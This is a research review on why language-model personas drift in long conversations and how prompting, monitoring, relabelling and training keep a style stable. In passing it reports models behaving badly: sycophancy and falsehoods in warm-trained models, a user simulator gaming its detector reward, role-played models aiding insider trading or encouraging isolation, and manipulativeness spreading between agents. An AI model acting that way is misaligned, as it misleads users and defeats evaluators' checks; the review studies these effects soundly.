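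A change of subject can also hide dominance more easily than coldness, because people can be cold about anything but can take charge only when there is something to decide. A seller who dictates the terms and then chats about the weather hasn't necessarily become submissive. A fair test would have to give the persona the same kind of decision at several points, such as a request to move a meeting at turns 2, 20 and 40. It should also give the same request to a default model with a matching conversation history, and raters shouldn't know which turn each reply came from.

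## What pulls a model out of its style?

The persona prompt usually stays in the model's context for the whole conversation, so a model that drifts still has its instructions. Three explanations for the drift are plausible, and they make different predictions.

| Cause | Drift should depend on | The style should move towards |
|---|---|---|
| Attention decay | How much other text has built up | No particular style |
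| The default persona | What the user asks for | The helpful assistant |
| The counterpart | How the counterpart behaves | Whatever that behaviour invites |

The causes can also combine. A cold seller might soften by message 20 for any or all of three reasons: the prompt has less influence, the seller has spent ten messages explaining delivery terms, and the buyer is charming.

### Attention decay

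A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it draws on all the earlier ones and gives each a weight, called attention. The weights add up to 1, so any weight on new messages leaves less for the prompt. If a model weighted all tokens equally, a 200-token prompt would have 20% of the attention in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 5% in one of 4,000.

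In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) first proposed that this shrinking share causes drift. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B Chat talk to each other, each with its own prompt, such as "Always reply in French." In every round, they replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a program scored the answer, for instance by how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, the model followed its own prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages.

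Li and colleagues then tracked the prompt's share of attention in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model weighted all tokens equally, the share would have fallen steadily, so length alone can't explain the drop. They propose a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer, the text a model generates stays within the narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while the partner's text adds new directions. If this is right, a model should keep its style better in a long monologue than in a dialogue of the same length.

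Two declines that happen together don't prove that one causes the other, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers therefore tested a method called split-softmax, which gives the prompt more attention. If π is the prompt's normal share and k is a number between 0 and 1:

new weight of a prompt token = old weight × πᵏ / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

The weights still add up to 1, but the prompt's share rises from π to πᵏ. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% becomes 50%, and a share of 4% becomes 20%.

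Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods lower a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the fair way to compare them is by how much stability each provides for the same loss. Split-softmax generally did as well as the alternatives or better. At a similar loss, however, it worked best early in a 16-turn conversation, and repeating the prompt worked better later.

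This shows that extra attention to the prompt helps, but not that a loss of attention caused the problem, since extra attention could help even if none had been lost. The test also used only five prompts, in all 20 ordered pairs. Most of the wider set of 100 prompts concerned things like languages and answer formats rather than manner.

Later work suggests that attention decay is at most part of the explanation. *Persistent Personas?* found that characters faded faster when users made ordinary requests than when users interviewed the character, even after controlling for the number of tokens. The content of the messages therefore matters as well as their length. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* found that repeating the full persona slowed the decline by at most 38%, while instructions about specific behaviour slowed it by 87%. If attention decay were the only cause, repeating the persona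 should have worked better.

Some personas may not fade at all. Haase and five colleagues (2026) had six models play patients with eating disorders, based on published cases, and concluded that the models were "too stable and too inaccurate". Attention decay should affect any long conversation, so a stable persona needs further explanation. Talking about the patient's illness may keep bringing up the persona.

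### The pull of the default persona

Attention decay could explain why a style fades, but not why the helpful assistant replaces it. Lu and colleagues provide the best account of where the assistant persona sits inside a model and what moves a model towards it or away from it. They used the recordings of 275 roles to define a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis:

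Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation while fully playing a role

A judge model first removed the replies that didn't show the assigned role. The researchers then calculated the axis at every layer of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In the middle layers, the axis closely matched the main direction along which the roles differed.

They steered the models along the axis to check that it affects behaviour. Moving a model away from the assistant end made it play its role more fully. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering too far produced mystical, theatrical prose instead, especially in Llama and Gemma.

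Lu and colleagues also looked for conversations that move a model along the axis without any such push. Three other models played users, and each held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. Coding and writing kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI steadily moved them away.

Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models at the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands for self-reflection moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. The assistant style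 doesn't seem to erode gradually, although the user's messages also depend on the conversation so far.

Attention decay can't explain this drift, because the models had no system prompt to lose sight of. Lu and colleagues limited it with a method called activation capping. Let v be the Assistant Axis, h the model's activation at one layer, and τ the lowest permitted position on the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

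The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies towards the assistant end. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, while one at 2 moves up to 5. The researchers applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. The cap reduced harmful replies to prompts that assign a villainous role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The capped models also stopped encouraging distressed users to withdraw from other people.

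Most of this research concerns models drifting away from the assistant, but an assigned style usually drifts towards it. In one case study, a prompt told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the assistant. When the user asked practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen gradually moved back towards the assistant. It had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs.

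On this account, practical requests move a model towards the assistant persona, and emotional or philosophical ones move it away, whichever persona it started with. This would explain why models slipped out of fictional characters faster when giving out recipes than when talking about the characters' lives.

But the axis can't fully explain changes in warmth. In one conversation, Qwen moved away from the assistant end by becoming warmer, telling an isolated user "I will be with you forever". The assistant end has some connection with warmth, since pushing models towards it before their assistant training made them describe themselves as friendly or kind more often. In Qwen, though, empathetic and blunt roles differed mainly along another direction.

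The cold adviser tested by Reani and colleagues lost about twice as much of its distance from the default in mental health conversations as in finance ones. If it had softened only by returning to the assistant end of the axis, it should have softened more slowly in emotional conversations. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that the user's distress itself made the adviser warmer.

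### Complementarity

Interpersonal theory predicts that one person's style invites a particular style in reply, a pattern called complementarity. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, summarise it as warmth inviting warmth, dominance inviting submissiveness, and submissiveness inviting dominance. Coldness likewise invites coldness. In coordinates, a counterpart at (warmth, dominance) invites a reply at (warmth, −dominance). The table applies this to a persona meant to be cold and dominant.

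| Counterpart | Style invited | Pressure on the cold, dominant persona |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and dominant | Warm and submissive | Against both traits |
| Warm and submissive | Warm and dominant | Against coldness |
| Cold and dominant | Cold and submissive | Against dominance |
| Cold and submissive | Cold and dominant | None |

A seller should therefore find it easy to stay in charge but hard to stay cold with a friendly, pleading buyer, and the reverse with an aggressive one.

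People don't follow this pattern exactly. When 40 people talked to the simulated patient built by Pielage and colleagues, the patient's initial dominance made them more submissive, as the theory predicts. Most people then settled at a moderate level of dominance. In one 50-turn conversation, the person and the patient took turns being dominant while their warmth rose and fell together. Because the system kept changing the patient's prompt, these results are evidence about the people rather than the model.

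A model could also copy its counterpart. Copying and complementarity both predict that warmth produces warmth, but they make opposite predictions about dominance. A seller that copies a domineering buyer becomes more domineering, while one that complements the buyer becomes more submissive.

### When two models talk

There is good evidence that models copy each other. Li and colleagues' chatbots started to follow their partners' instructions, and Luo and Laban call the gradual mirroring of a partner "echoing" in *SPASM*. If a researcher uses the same model to play a cold seller and a warm buyer, the two may come to sound alike even if neither has moved towards the model's default style.

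*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* looked for copying in pairs such as a principal and a teacher. In people, the lower-status speaker usually adjusts more. The researchers counted eight classes of common words, such as articles and pronouns, in 1,270 conversations. For example, if pronouns make up 1% of the words principals use with each other and 4% of those teachers use with each other, a principal who reaches 3% with a teacher counts as having adjusted on pronouns, because 3% is closer to the teachers' usual rate. A speaker's score is the number of the eight classes on which they adjust.

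In the four models from outside the GPT family, both sides scored between 6 and 7.1, with no significant difference by status. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored about 4, the score expected by chance if each class were equally likely to go either way. The paper calls the high scores mutual coordination, but they are strangely high. If the principal is closer to the teachers' rate and the teacher is closer to the principals', the two have swapped rates rather than converged. The measure may therefore also pick up differences between mixed-status and same-status conversations that are unrelated to copying.

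The same study has some evidence that dominance invites submission, as complementarity predicts. In all six models, agents were persuaded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when the other speaker had the higher status. The effect is small, though, and a job title is not the same as a dominant manner. According to Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, the GPT models stopped favouring high-status speakers when told to ignore status, but the open models didn't.

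Some models influence their partners more than others do. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic region of a map of text similarity, whatever the topic. The same happened when both speakers had a neutral role instead of opposing sides. When different models debated, they moved towards each other's regions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

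A persona's stability therefore depends partly on which model it is talking to. *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?* (2025) also found that how well agents kept their assigned Big Five traits varied with the combination of models and the kind of conversation. A persona that stays cold with one model may soften with another, so experimenters should test it with the one it will face.

Two copies of one model can also amplify a tendency they share. *Attractor States* recounts Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One suggested explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. Complementarity would predict a similar loop, since each side's warmth invites more from the other.

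In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of agents answer 36 personal questions on subjects such as friendship and regret, and measured how their traits changed. Larger models drifted more, whereas in *Persistent Personas?* larger models kept their characters better. The two results are compatible because Choi and colleagues' main comparison used models with no assigned persona, which could only drift away from their defaults. The questions were also on the kind of emotional subjects that moved models away from the assistant persona in Lu and colleagues' study.

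Choi and colleagues then gave personas to two of the models that had drifted most, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Some personas were sensitive and empathetic, and others were outgoing and goal-oriented. The researchers concluded that assigning a persona may not prevent drift. They paired similar personas with each other, so the test doesn't show what happens when a cold agent meets a warm one.

### Do agents stay warm under hostility?

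Vaccaro and Curhan claim that AI agents can stay warm when a counterpart is hostile, and dominant when a counterpart makes emotional appeals, because the agents lack human emotional and cognitive limitations. Their only source for this claim is a six-page conference abstract by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues on how stable simulated people are over time.

That group's fuller study, *Stable Personas*, doesn't support the claim. Its ADHD personas talked only to a neutral questioner, who never insulted or pleaded with them. Their symptoms still became less visible, so the study recommends reinforcing personas that have to last. In their later work on simulated students, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues define stability as holding "under a defined prompting and interaction procedure", so a result from a neutral partner shouldn't be extended to a hostile one.

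The reasoning behind the claim is also incomplete. A model doesn't need emotions to react to an insult, because the insult becomes part of the text it uses to generate its next reply. Vaccaro and Curhan are more convincing when they say that a hostile negotiation won't affect the next one, provided the agent starts each negotiation with a fresh context.

The most direct test of how agents respond to an angry counterpart is by Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*. They assigned buyers and sellers one of six emotional states, including anger, sadness and a neutral baseline, and had them haggle over 350 products. Both sides ran on the same model, which was one of five older ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast per round for angry buyers as for happy ones. But angry buyers accepted a deal in only 0.39% of negotiations,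 compared with 28.91% for happy buyers. (Half the buyers had budgets below the seller's cost, so a valid deal was possible only half the time.)

The sellers' concessions look like submission in response to dominance, and they count against the idea that a counterpart's behaviour doesn't affect an agent. The difference in how fast sellers conceded may be exaggerated, though, because negotiations lasted about 6 rounds with angry buyers and 14 with happy ones, so any large early concessions would weigh more heavily in the average for angry buyers. Luca and colleagues also measured prices rather than manner, and a seller can cut the price politely or with contempt.

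The nearest evidence on warmth comes from *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026). Agents with default, benevolent and malicious personas played 120 social dilemma games, in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. Afterwards, the default agents scored higher on Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people. Similar changes occurred when all the players had the same persona, so the games must account for some of the effect. In Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, however, many of the changes were larger when the personas were mixed, so malicious players can apparently make a default agent less kind, at least by these scores.

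Warm agents are still likely to do better than people here, because developers can train them to. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) creates training examples in which a user is blunt and critical and the assistant stays warm and calm. The instructions for writing the assistant's replies include a rule to "acknowledge tension without mirroring hostility". A model trained this way would resist the pull of complementarity, but only when its assigned style is warm. The same training would probably make a cold persona harder to maintain.

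Researchers don't always want an agent that never reacts to hostility. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency* that models under sustained provocation tend either to repeat themselves mechanically or to break character. Their example is a calm, introverted woman who should move from politeness to cold withdrawal as the provocation continues. Her warmth would fall while her introversion stayed the same. This would be a failure in an experiment that needs constant warmth, but it may be the more faithful result in a simulated person.

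The other half of Vaccaro and Curhan's claim, that agents stay dominant when someone appeals to their emotions, has even less evidence. Luca and colleagues' sad buyers come closest to testing it. When they reached a deal, they got an average discount of 10.0%, compared with 8.6% for neutral buyers, a small difference given how much the models varied. But the sad buyers were instructed to show moderate flexibility, so they weren't necessarily pleading for a lower price.

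## What keeps a style in place, and at what cost?

Split-softmax and limits on activations can slow drift, but both require access to a model's internals. Anyone who uses a closed model can change only the text it receives. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* is the most thorough comparison of ways to slow drift by changing that text. In it, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with high or moderate ADHD symptoms. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half by the student and half by a friend who asked about the school day.

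After every four turns, four model judges that hadn't seen the persona prompt rated the latest four turns on 18 symptoms, for a total between 0 and 54. This gave seven checkpoints per conversation. A sixth of the conversations ran without any intervention. In the others, the researchers added one of three messages before some of the student's replies:

- **The whole persona** repeats the original persona prompt word for word.
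- **A short reminder** tells the model, in two fixed sentences, to remember its persona and reflect it naturally.
- **A specific instruction** comes from a separate model, the monitor. It reads the persona, the last four turns and a table that compares each symptom's current score with its score at the first checkpoint. It then writes two to four sentences about which behaviour to show more or less of.

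The model saw the message for one reply only, and the friend never saw it.

Suppose a seller who should be cold and dominant has just written "No rush, talk it over at the weekend!" A short reminder would tell the seller to stay in character. A monitor might write: "You have stopped setting deadlines and started reassuring the buyer. Name a deadline in your next message and leave out the reassurance."

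The researchers also varied when they sent the message. On the fixed schedule, they sent it after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. On the drift-triggered schedule, they sent it after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 at which the score differed from its starting level by about 4.3 points or more. They tested the specific instruction only on the drift-triggered schedule.

| Message and timing | Mean score, first to last | Median change | Later decline per checkpoint | Reduction in later decline |
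|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 to 7.6 | −21.0 | 2.39 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 to 10.9 | −15.5 | 1.86 | 22% |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 to 10.6 | −15.2 | 1.74 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed | 26.3 to 13.2 | −13.2 | 1.56 | 35% |
| Whole persona, triggered | 26.2 to 12.9 | −12.9 | 1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, triggered | 26.6 to 18.9 | −6.9 | 0.32 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period from checkpoint 2 onwards, when the messages could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the specific instruction prevented about two thirds of the loss:

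later decline: (2.39 − 0.32) / 2.39 = 87%

whole conversation: (21.0 − 6.9) / 21.0 = 67%

The two figures differ because the students lost many of their symptoms very early. With the specific instruction, the mean score fell by a total of 7.7 points. A decline of 0.32 points per interval over five intervals accounts for only 1.6 of these, so roughly 6 points were lost between the first two checkpoints, before the monitor could have any effect. Starting the monitor earlier might prevent some of this loss, but the researchers didn't test that.

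### When to repeat the persona

Repeating the persona works briefly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checkpoints when the persona was repeated and fell by an average of 5.2 points when it wasn't, though the 5.2-point drop includes the steep early decline. The last checkpoint came just after a repeat, so the final scores in the table make the fixed schedule look more effective than it was.

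In a separate set of conversations, the researchers repeated the persona after every checkpoint from 2 to 6. The final score was almost the same as on the normal schedule, but the score at checkpoint 6, where the normal schedule had no recent repeat, was 4.6 points higher. This favours frequent repeats when a style has to stay steady throughout a conversation.

Waiting for drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The two schedules differed by 0.11 points per checkpoint, which was not significant, and the trigger used more messages. It fired a median of four times out of five for the whole persona and five out of five for the reminder, compared with three messages on the fixed schedule. A trigger set at about 4 points is bound to fire often when scores fall by more than that at the start, so a less sensitive trigger could still be useful.

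The full persona description slowed the decline slightly more than the short reminder did. For students with moderate symptoms, the reminder had no significant effect. If the same applies to interpersonal style, a mildly cold seller needs the full description more than an icy one does.

### Is the monitor as good as it looks?

The monitor's 87% probably overstates how well a persona survives. The monitor received scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges later used to measure success. The judges were also the same four models that played the students, and no human rated the conversations.

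The numerical target was the student's own score at the first checkpoint, so any mistake the student made at the start carried over into the target. If a seller should have a dominance of 0.8 but opens at 0.5, then 0.5 would count as correct in the monitor's table, and a later message at 0.8 would count as too dominant. The monitor also reads the persona description, which may correct some of this. A researcher can avoid the problem by setting the target in advance, using transcripts that people have rated.

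Some of the benefit may also be specific to ADHD. An instruction to show more restlessness gives the student a reason to mention symptoms, much as the scripted questions by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did. A cold seller has less need for a reason like this, because coldness can show on any subject. The researchers didn't measure whether the corrected conversations still sounded natural.

The control conversations had no extra message, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from simply interrupting the conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, did include a placebo. Its remedy was a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and demonstrated an output format. It raised compliance with four other formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a similar exchange that didn't mention a persona worked just as well. The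 three messages in the ADHD study had quite different effects, so their content must matter, but a placebo would show how much.

The monitor also takes a lot of work to run. The four judges filled in 28 questionnaires per conversation, for only 14 replies by the student. Repeating the persona needs no judges, so it is sensible to try that first.

### Labelling who said what

When two models talk to each other, part of the problem may be how they receive the conversation history. Chat models expect a user and an assistant, but in a negotiation between two agents, each is the other's user. Luo and Laban store the history with neutral speaker names. Before each reply, they relabel it so that each agent sees its own messages under "self" and the other's under "partner", without changing the wording or order of the messages.

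Relabelling was compared with the usual labels in conversations of up to 20 messages. Each persona answered questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during the conversation, and drift was measured by how much the meaning of its answers changed. Relabelling reduced emotional drift by 0.75 standard deviations in GPT-4o mini, 0.41 in Qwen-Plus and 0.27 in DeepSeek-V3.2. The effect on motivation was much smaller in the last two models.

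The effect on echoing, or copying the partner, was larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the usual labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new ones. A model judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so echoing disappeared completely only if the annotators were right. Even so, relabelling takes almost no effort. It won't stop a cold seller from softening towards a charming buyer, but it should make the seller less likely to start talking like a buyer.

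### Training a model to stay in character

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to stay consistent with their personas. Small open models had contradicted their personas even when reminded of the role at every step of a simulated conversation. In one common failure, a model playing a depressed patient became cheerful after a few kind words.

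A larger model judged consistency in three ways. For example, a patient whose prompt includes a fear of crowds might mention avoiding parties early on but later enjoy one.

- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the patient's lines that fit the prompt. The line about enjoying the party doesn't.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of lines that fit everything the patient said before. The same line fails again, because it contradicts the earlier one.
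- **Q&A consistency** compares answers to questions such as "Does this patient like crowds?" The judge answers once from the prompt and again from the conversation after each turn.

The researchers used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for training Llama 3.1 8B. In each round, the model held whole conversations, the judge scored its lines, and an algorithm made high-scoring lines more likely. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for a chat partner, 37.6% for a patient and 20.6% for a student with a preferred way of learning. The trained model also stayed consistent in longer conversations and did better than models trained on fixed examples.

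The paper's summary describes this 58.5% rise in consistency as a reduction of over 55% in inconsistency, which is a different quantity. Llama's consistency as a chat partner was 0.62 in an earlier test in the same paper. A 58.5% rise from there would bring it to 0.98 and remove about 95% of the inconsistency.

Some of the gain may be specific to Llama. Mistral 7B scored 0.96 as a chat partner without any of this training, so changing the model might have helped nearly as much. The reward also fits interpersonal style poorly, because the judge only labels each line as consistent or inconsistent. A seller whose coldness fades from 0.8 to 0.4 might pass on every line. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of tone, such as a patient becoming calmer after good advice.

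A model can also satisfy a consistency judge by reciting its persona. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in models that play users of an AI assistant. They rewarded their model for communicating the user's assigned request and for fooling a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones. With a fixed detector, the model learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing fewer, longer messages, so they retrained the detector every 25 steps.

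The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, passed the study's naturalness test in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for a prompted GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is lenient, since a conversation passes if it fools any one of three detectors. The test doesn't measure warmth or dominance, but the same kind of reward could stop a persona trained to be cold from announcing its coldness in every message.

### Changing the style on purpose

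Sometimes the style should change, as when a trainee calms an angry patient. The system by Pielage and colleagues controls such changes with a state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and has rules for moving between them. Each of the five warmth prompts and five dominance prompts is one state. After every user message, the program works as follows:

1. A model rates the warmth and dominance of the message and updates an estimate of the user's current style.
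2. The program calculates the probability of each possible next state for the patient.
3. It draws a state for warmth and another for dominance, and puts their two paragraphs into the patient's prompt.
4. The patient replies.

For the simulated patient, the probabilities in step 2 were a weighted average:

next state = 0.5 × current state + 0.3 × previous probabilities + 0.1 × default state + 0.1 × user's style

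The current and default states also spread a little probability to their neighbours. The user's style has a weight of only 0.1, so one kind sentence is unlikely to transform a hostile patient, but sustained kindness gradually shifts the probabilities.

This makes the intended style explicit at every turn, so a researcher can tell a planned change from drift. The patient also gets a fresh description of its style before each reply. But the ratings in step 1 are unreliable. GPT-4.1 mini, which rated messages in the user study, matched the experts' dominance score on at most 10% of test messages and their warmth score on at most 29%.

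Nobody has tested whether the system can hold a style constant. A researcher could test this by setting the user's weight to zero and always choosing the most probable state, but the program would then just repeat the same prompt before every reply.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

A stable style can still have side effects on what the model says. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

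The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of the averages in its results. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could therefore miss the problem.

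To check whether training in general caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. GPT-4o's cold training used a lower learning rate, which may have limited any increase in errors, but the two open models used the same settings for warm and cold training.

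Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the drop in accuracy. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original answers or warm versions of them. On the three question sets that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of about 6 points with either version. They conclude that the main problem is training on conversations that don't resemble the test questions.

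This is good evidence that training can damage a model whatever its tone, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the Nature study did so much better than the warm ones after training on the same conversations. The studies also tested the models differently. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for two of their three test sets, while the Nature study had models answer in their own words, which lets a warm model go along with the user more easily. In the sycophancy test by Shi and colleagues, the untrained models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, so warmth could not have made them much worse.

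The loss of accuracy may come more from deference than from warmth. The warm rewriting in the Nature study added validating language as well as empathy, and accepting a user's wrong answer is submissive as well as friendly. If deference is the main cause, a persona that is both warm and dominant should lose less, because it would contradict people kindly. Neither study tested this, but Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement.

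Shi and colleagues tried a similar method with fewer training examples, which were warm for emotional support, firm when the user pushed an opinion, and direct for mathematics. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B resisted the user's opinion 9.6% of the time, up from 3.7%, and lost little accuracy on most other tests. But a model trained this way changes its manner with the subject, so it would be a poor choice for an experiment that needs constant warmth.

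Warm prompts can reduce accuracy too, though their effects vary more. In the Nature study, they raised error rates by up to 14 percentage points when users suggested wrong answers. Shi and colleagues found that a warm prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. The same prompt halved Llama's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt encouraged the model to reason in steps.

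### What else does a persona change?

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same tasks with and without a professional role, such as data scientist. The tasks came from real conversations and continued for three to five turns. Each included rules that a program could check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences.

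The models broke these rules more often when given a role. The share of replies that followed every rule fell by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, with the other five models between 17 and 30. This is a surprisingly large effect for a few added words, and the length of the replies didn't explain it. In the tests of fictional characters over 100 rounds, personas also mostly followed instructions less well than the default model.

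The roles also had benefits. Expert depth rose by 8 to 20 points in six of the models, and seven produced more complete plans, code or documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on neither measure. But most of the models gave slightly more unsupported details, such as invented statistics, mainly because their answers were longer.

The gains in expertise probably don't carry over to interpersonal style, because a job title brings expectations about content that "cold" or "dominant" doesn't. The loss of rule-following might carry over, though. A negotiation agent usually has a manner and also rules, such as never accepting less than €400. If a forceful persona makes the agent break that rule more often, a researcher could mistake the resulting bad deals for an effect of dominance.

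### A procedure for keeping a style stable

These findings suggest the following order of work for someone who needs a stable style.

1. Compare several models before trying to repair one. Mistral 7B was already more consistent as a chat partner than the untrained Llama.
2. Set target scores for warmth and dominance in advance, and have people rate some opening messages against them. Otherwise a monitor may preserve a style that was wrong from the start.
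3. If the counterpart is also a model, relabel the history as "self" and "partner" for each agent. This greatly reduced echoing and didn't require training.
4. Repeat the whole persona often, on a fixed schedule that starts early. The ADHD personas faded most steeply before the first repeat, and each repeat wore off quickly.
5. If the style still fades, add a monitor that names the behaviour to correct. Measure the result with different questions and human raters, because the 87% reduction came from the same symptom scale that guided the corrections.
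6. Run the same tasks without the persona and compare accuracy and rule-following. Include sad users and users who suggest wrong answers, since warm models made the most additional errors with them.
7. Train the model only if prompting isn't enough. Reward natural conversation as well as consistency, and if the persona is warm, include examples in which it disagrees with the user.

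## How do models compare with human actors?

A model that plays a cold seller can be compared with trained actors in the role, untrained people told to play it, or people who really are cold. Models tend to exaggerate compared with people who have the trait. But a hospital that would otherwise hire an actor to play an angry patient in staff training needs to know whether the model plays the part as well as the actor would. Similarly, a researcher who would otherwise give a volunteer a page of instructions for playing a cold negotiator needs to know whether the model does as well as the volunteer.

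### People told to adopt a style

Vaccaro and Curhan's case for AI agents depends partly on the claim that people are bad at maintaining extreme interpersonal styles, especially at being very warm and very dominant at the same time, even when explicitly told to. They cite a 2004 article by Nelson and Wheeler on managing two tensions in negotiation.

*The Tension Between Empathy and Assertiveness* (Mnookin, Peppet and Tulumello, 1996) suggests that many people find it hard to combine empathy and assertiveness because they experience the two as incompatible and feel they have to choose. It also suggests that the most effective negotiators develop expertise in both, so the difficulty may be a lack of practice rather than a fixed limit.

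Empathy and assertiveness, as the article uses the terms, are also easier to combine than warmth and dominance. Empathy means showing that you understand the other side, and assertiveness means stating and arguing for your own interests. A landlord who writes "I know your hours were cut, but I can't go below €900" does both without being especially warm or taking control of the conversation.

Vaccaro and Curhan also argue that people are imprecise, because an instruction to be "somewhat warm and somewhat dominant" means different things to different people. This is very plausible, but the research they cite is about how people in different countries use survey scales, not how they carry out instructions. Models have a similar problem, since the same adjectives change some models' style much more than others'.

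Their third complaint is that people change their behaviour in response to the other side, as complementarity predicts. Among the studies they cite, *The effects of self-emotion, counterpart emotion, and counterpart behavior on negotiator behavior* (Butt, Choi and Jaeger, 2005) examines how negotiators' behaviour is predicted by their own emotions and by their counterpart's emotions and behaviour. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft) uses a round-robin design, in which each person negotiates with several others, to examine how consistent people's behaviour is across partners. It treats this consistency as a sign of personality, so it covers stability in a negotiator's behaviour as well as change.

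Both studies examine how negotiators respond to each other, which is a different skill from deliberately holding an assigned style. People can clearly do the latter to some extent. Vaccaro and Curhan cite experiments in which strategic displays of positive emotion made a deal more likely, which would hardly be possible if negotiators couldn't adopt a manner on purpose. But we lack a measurement of how close an instructed person gets to a chosen point on the circumplex, and how long they stay there.

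### Actors on the circumplex

The recordings in *Seamless Interaction* are the obvious place to look for such a measurement. Researchers at Meta collected more than 4,000 hours of face-to-face conversation between pairs of people, using prompts based on the octants of the circumplex. About 1,320 of these hours are improvised scenes, for which the researchers recruited professional actors with improvisation experience. Most of the scenes have two actors, and some pair an actor with someone untrained.

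Untrained people recorded the other 2,745 hours, mostly without playing a role. In a typical conversation, one person described a time when someone had criticised them unfairly, and the other responded however felt natural. The researchers gave the harder styles to actors because behaviour such as bullying, paranoia and competitive bargaining is rare in a laboratory, and because exposing ordinary participants to some of it would be unethical.

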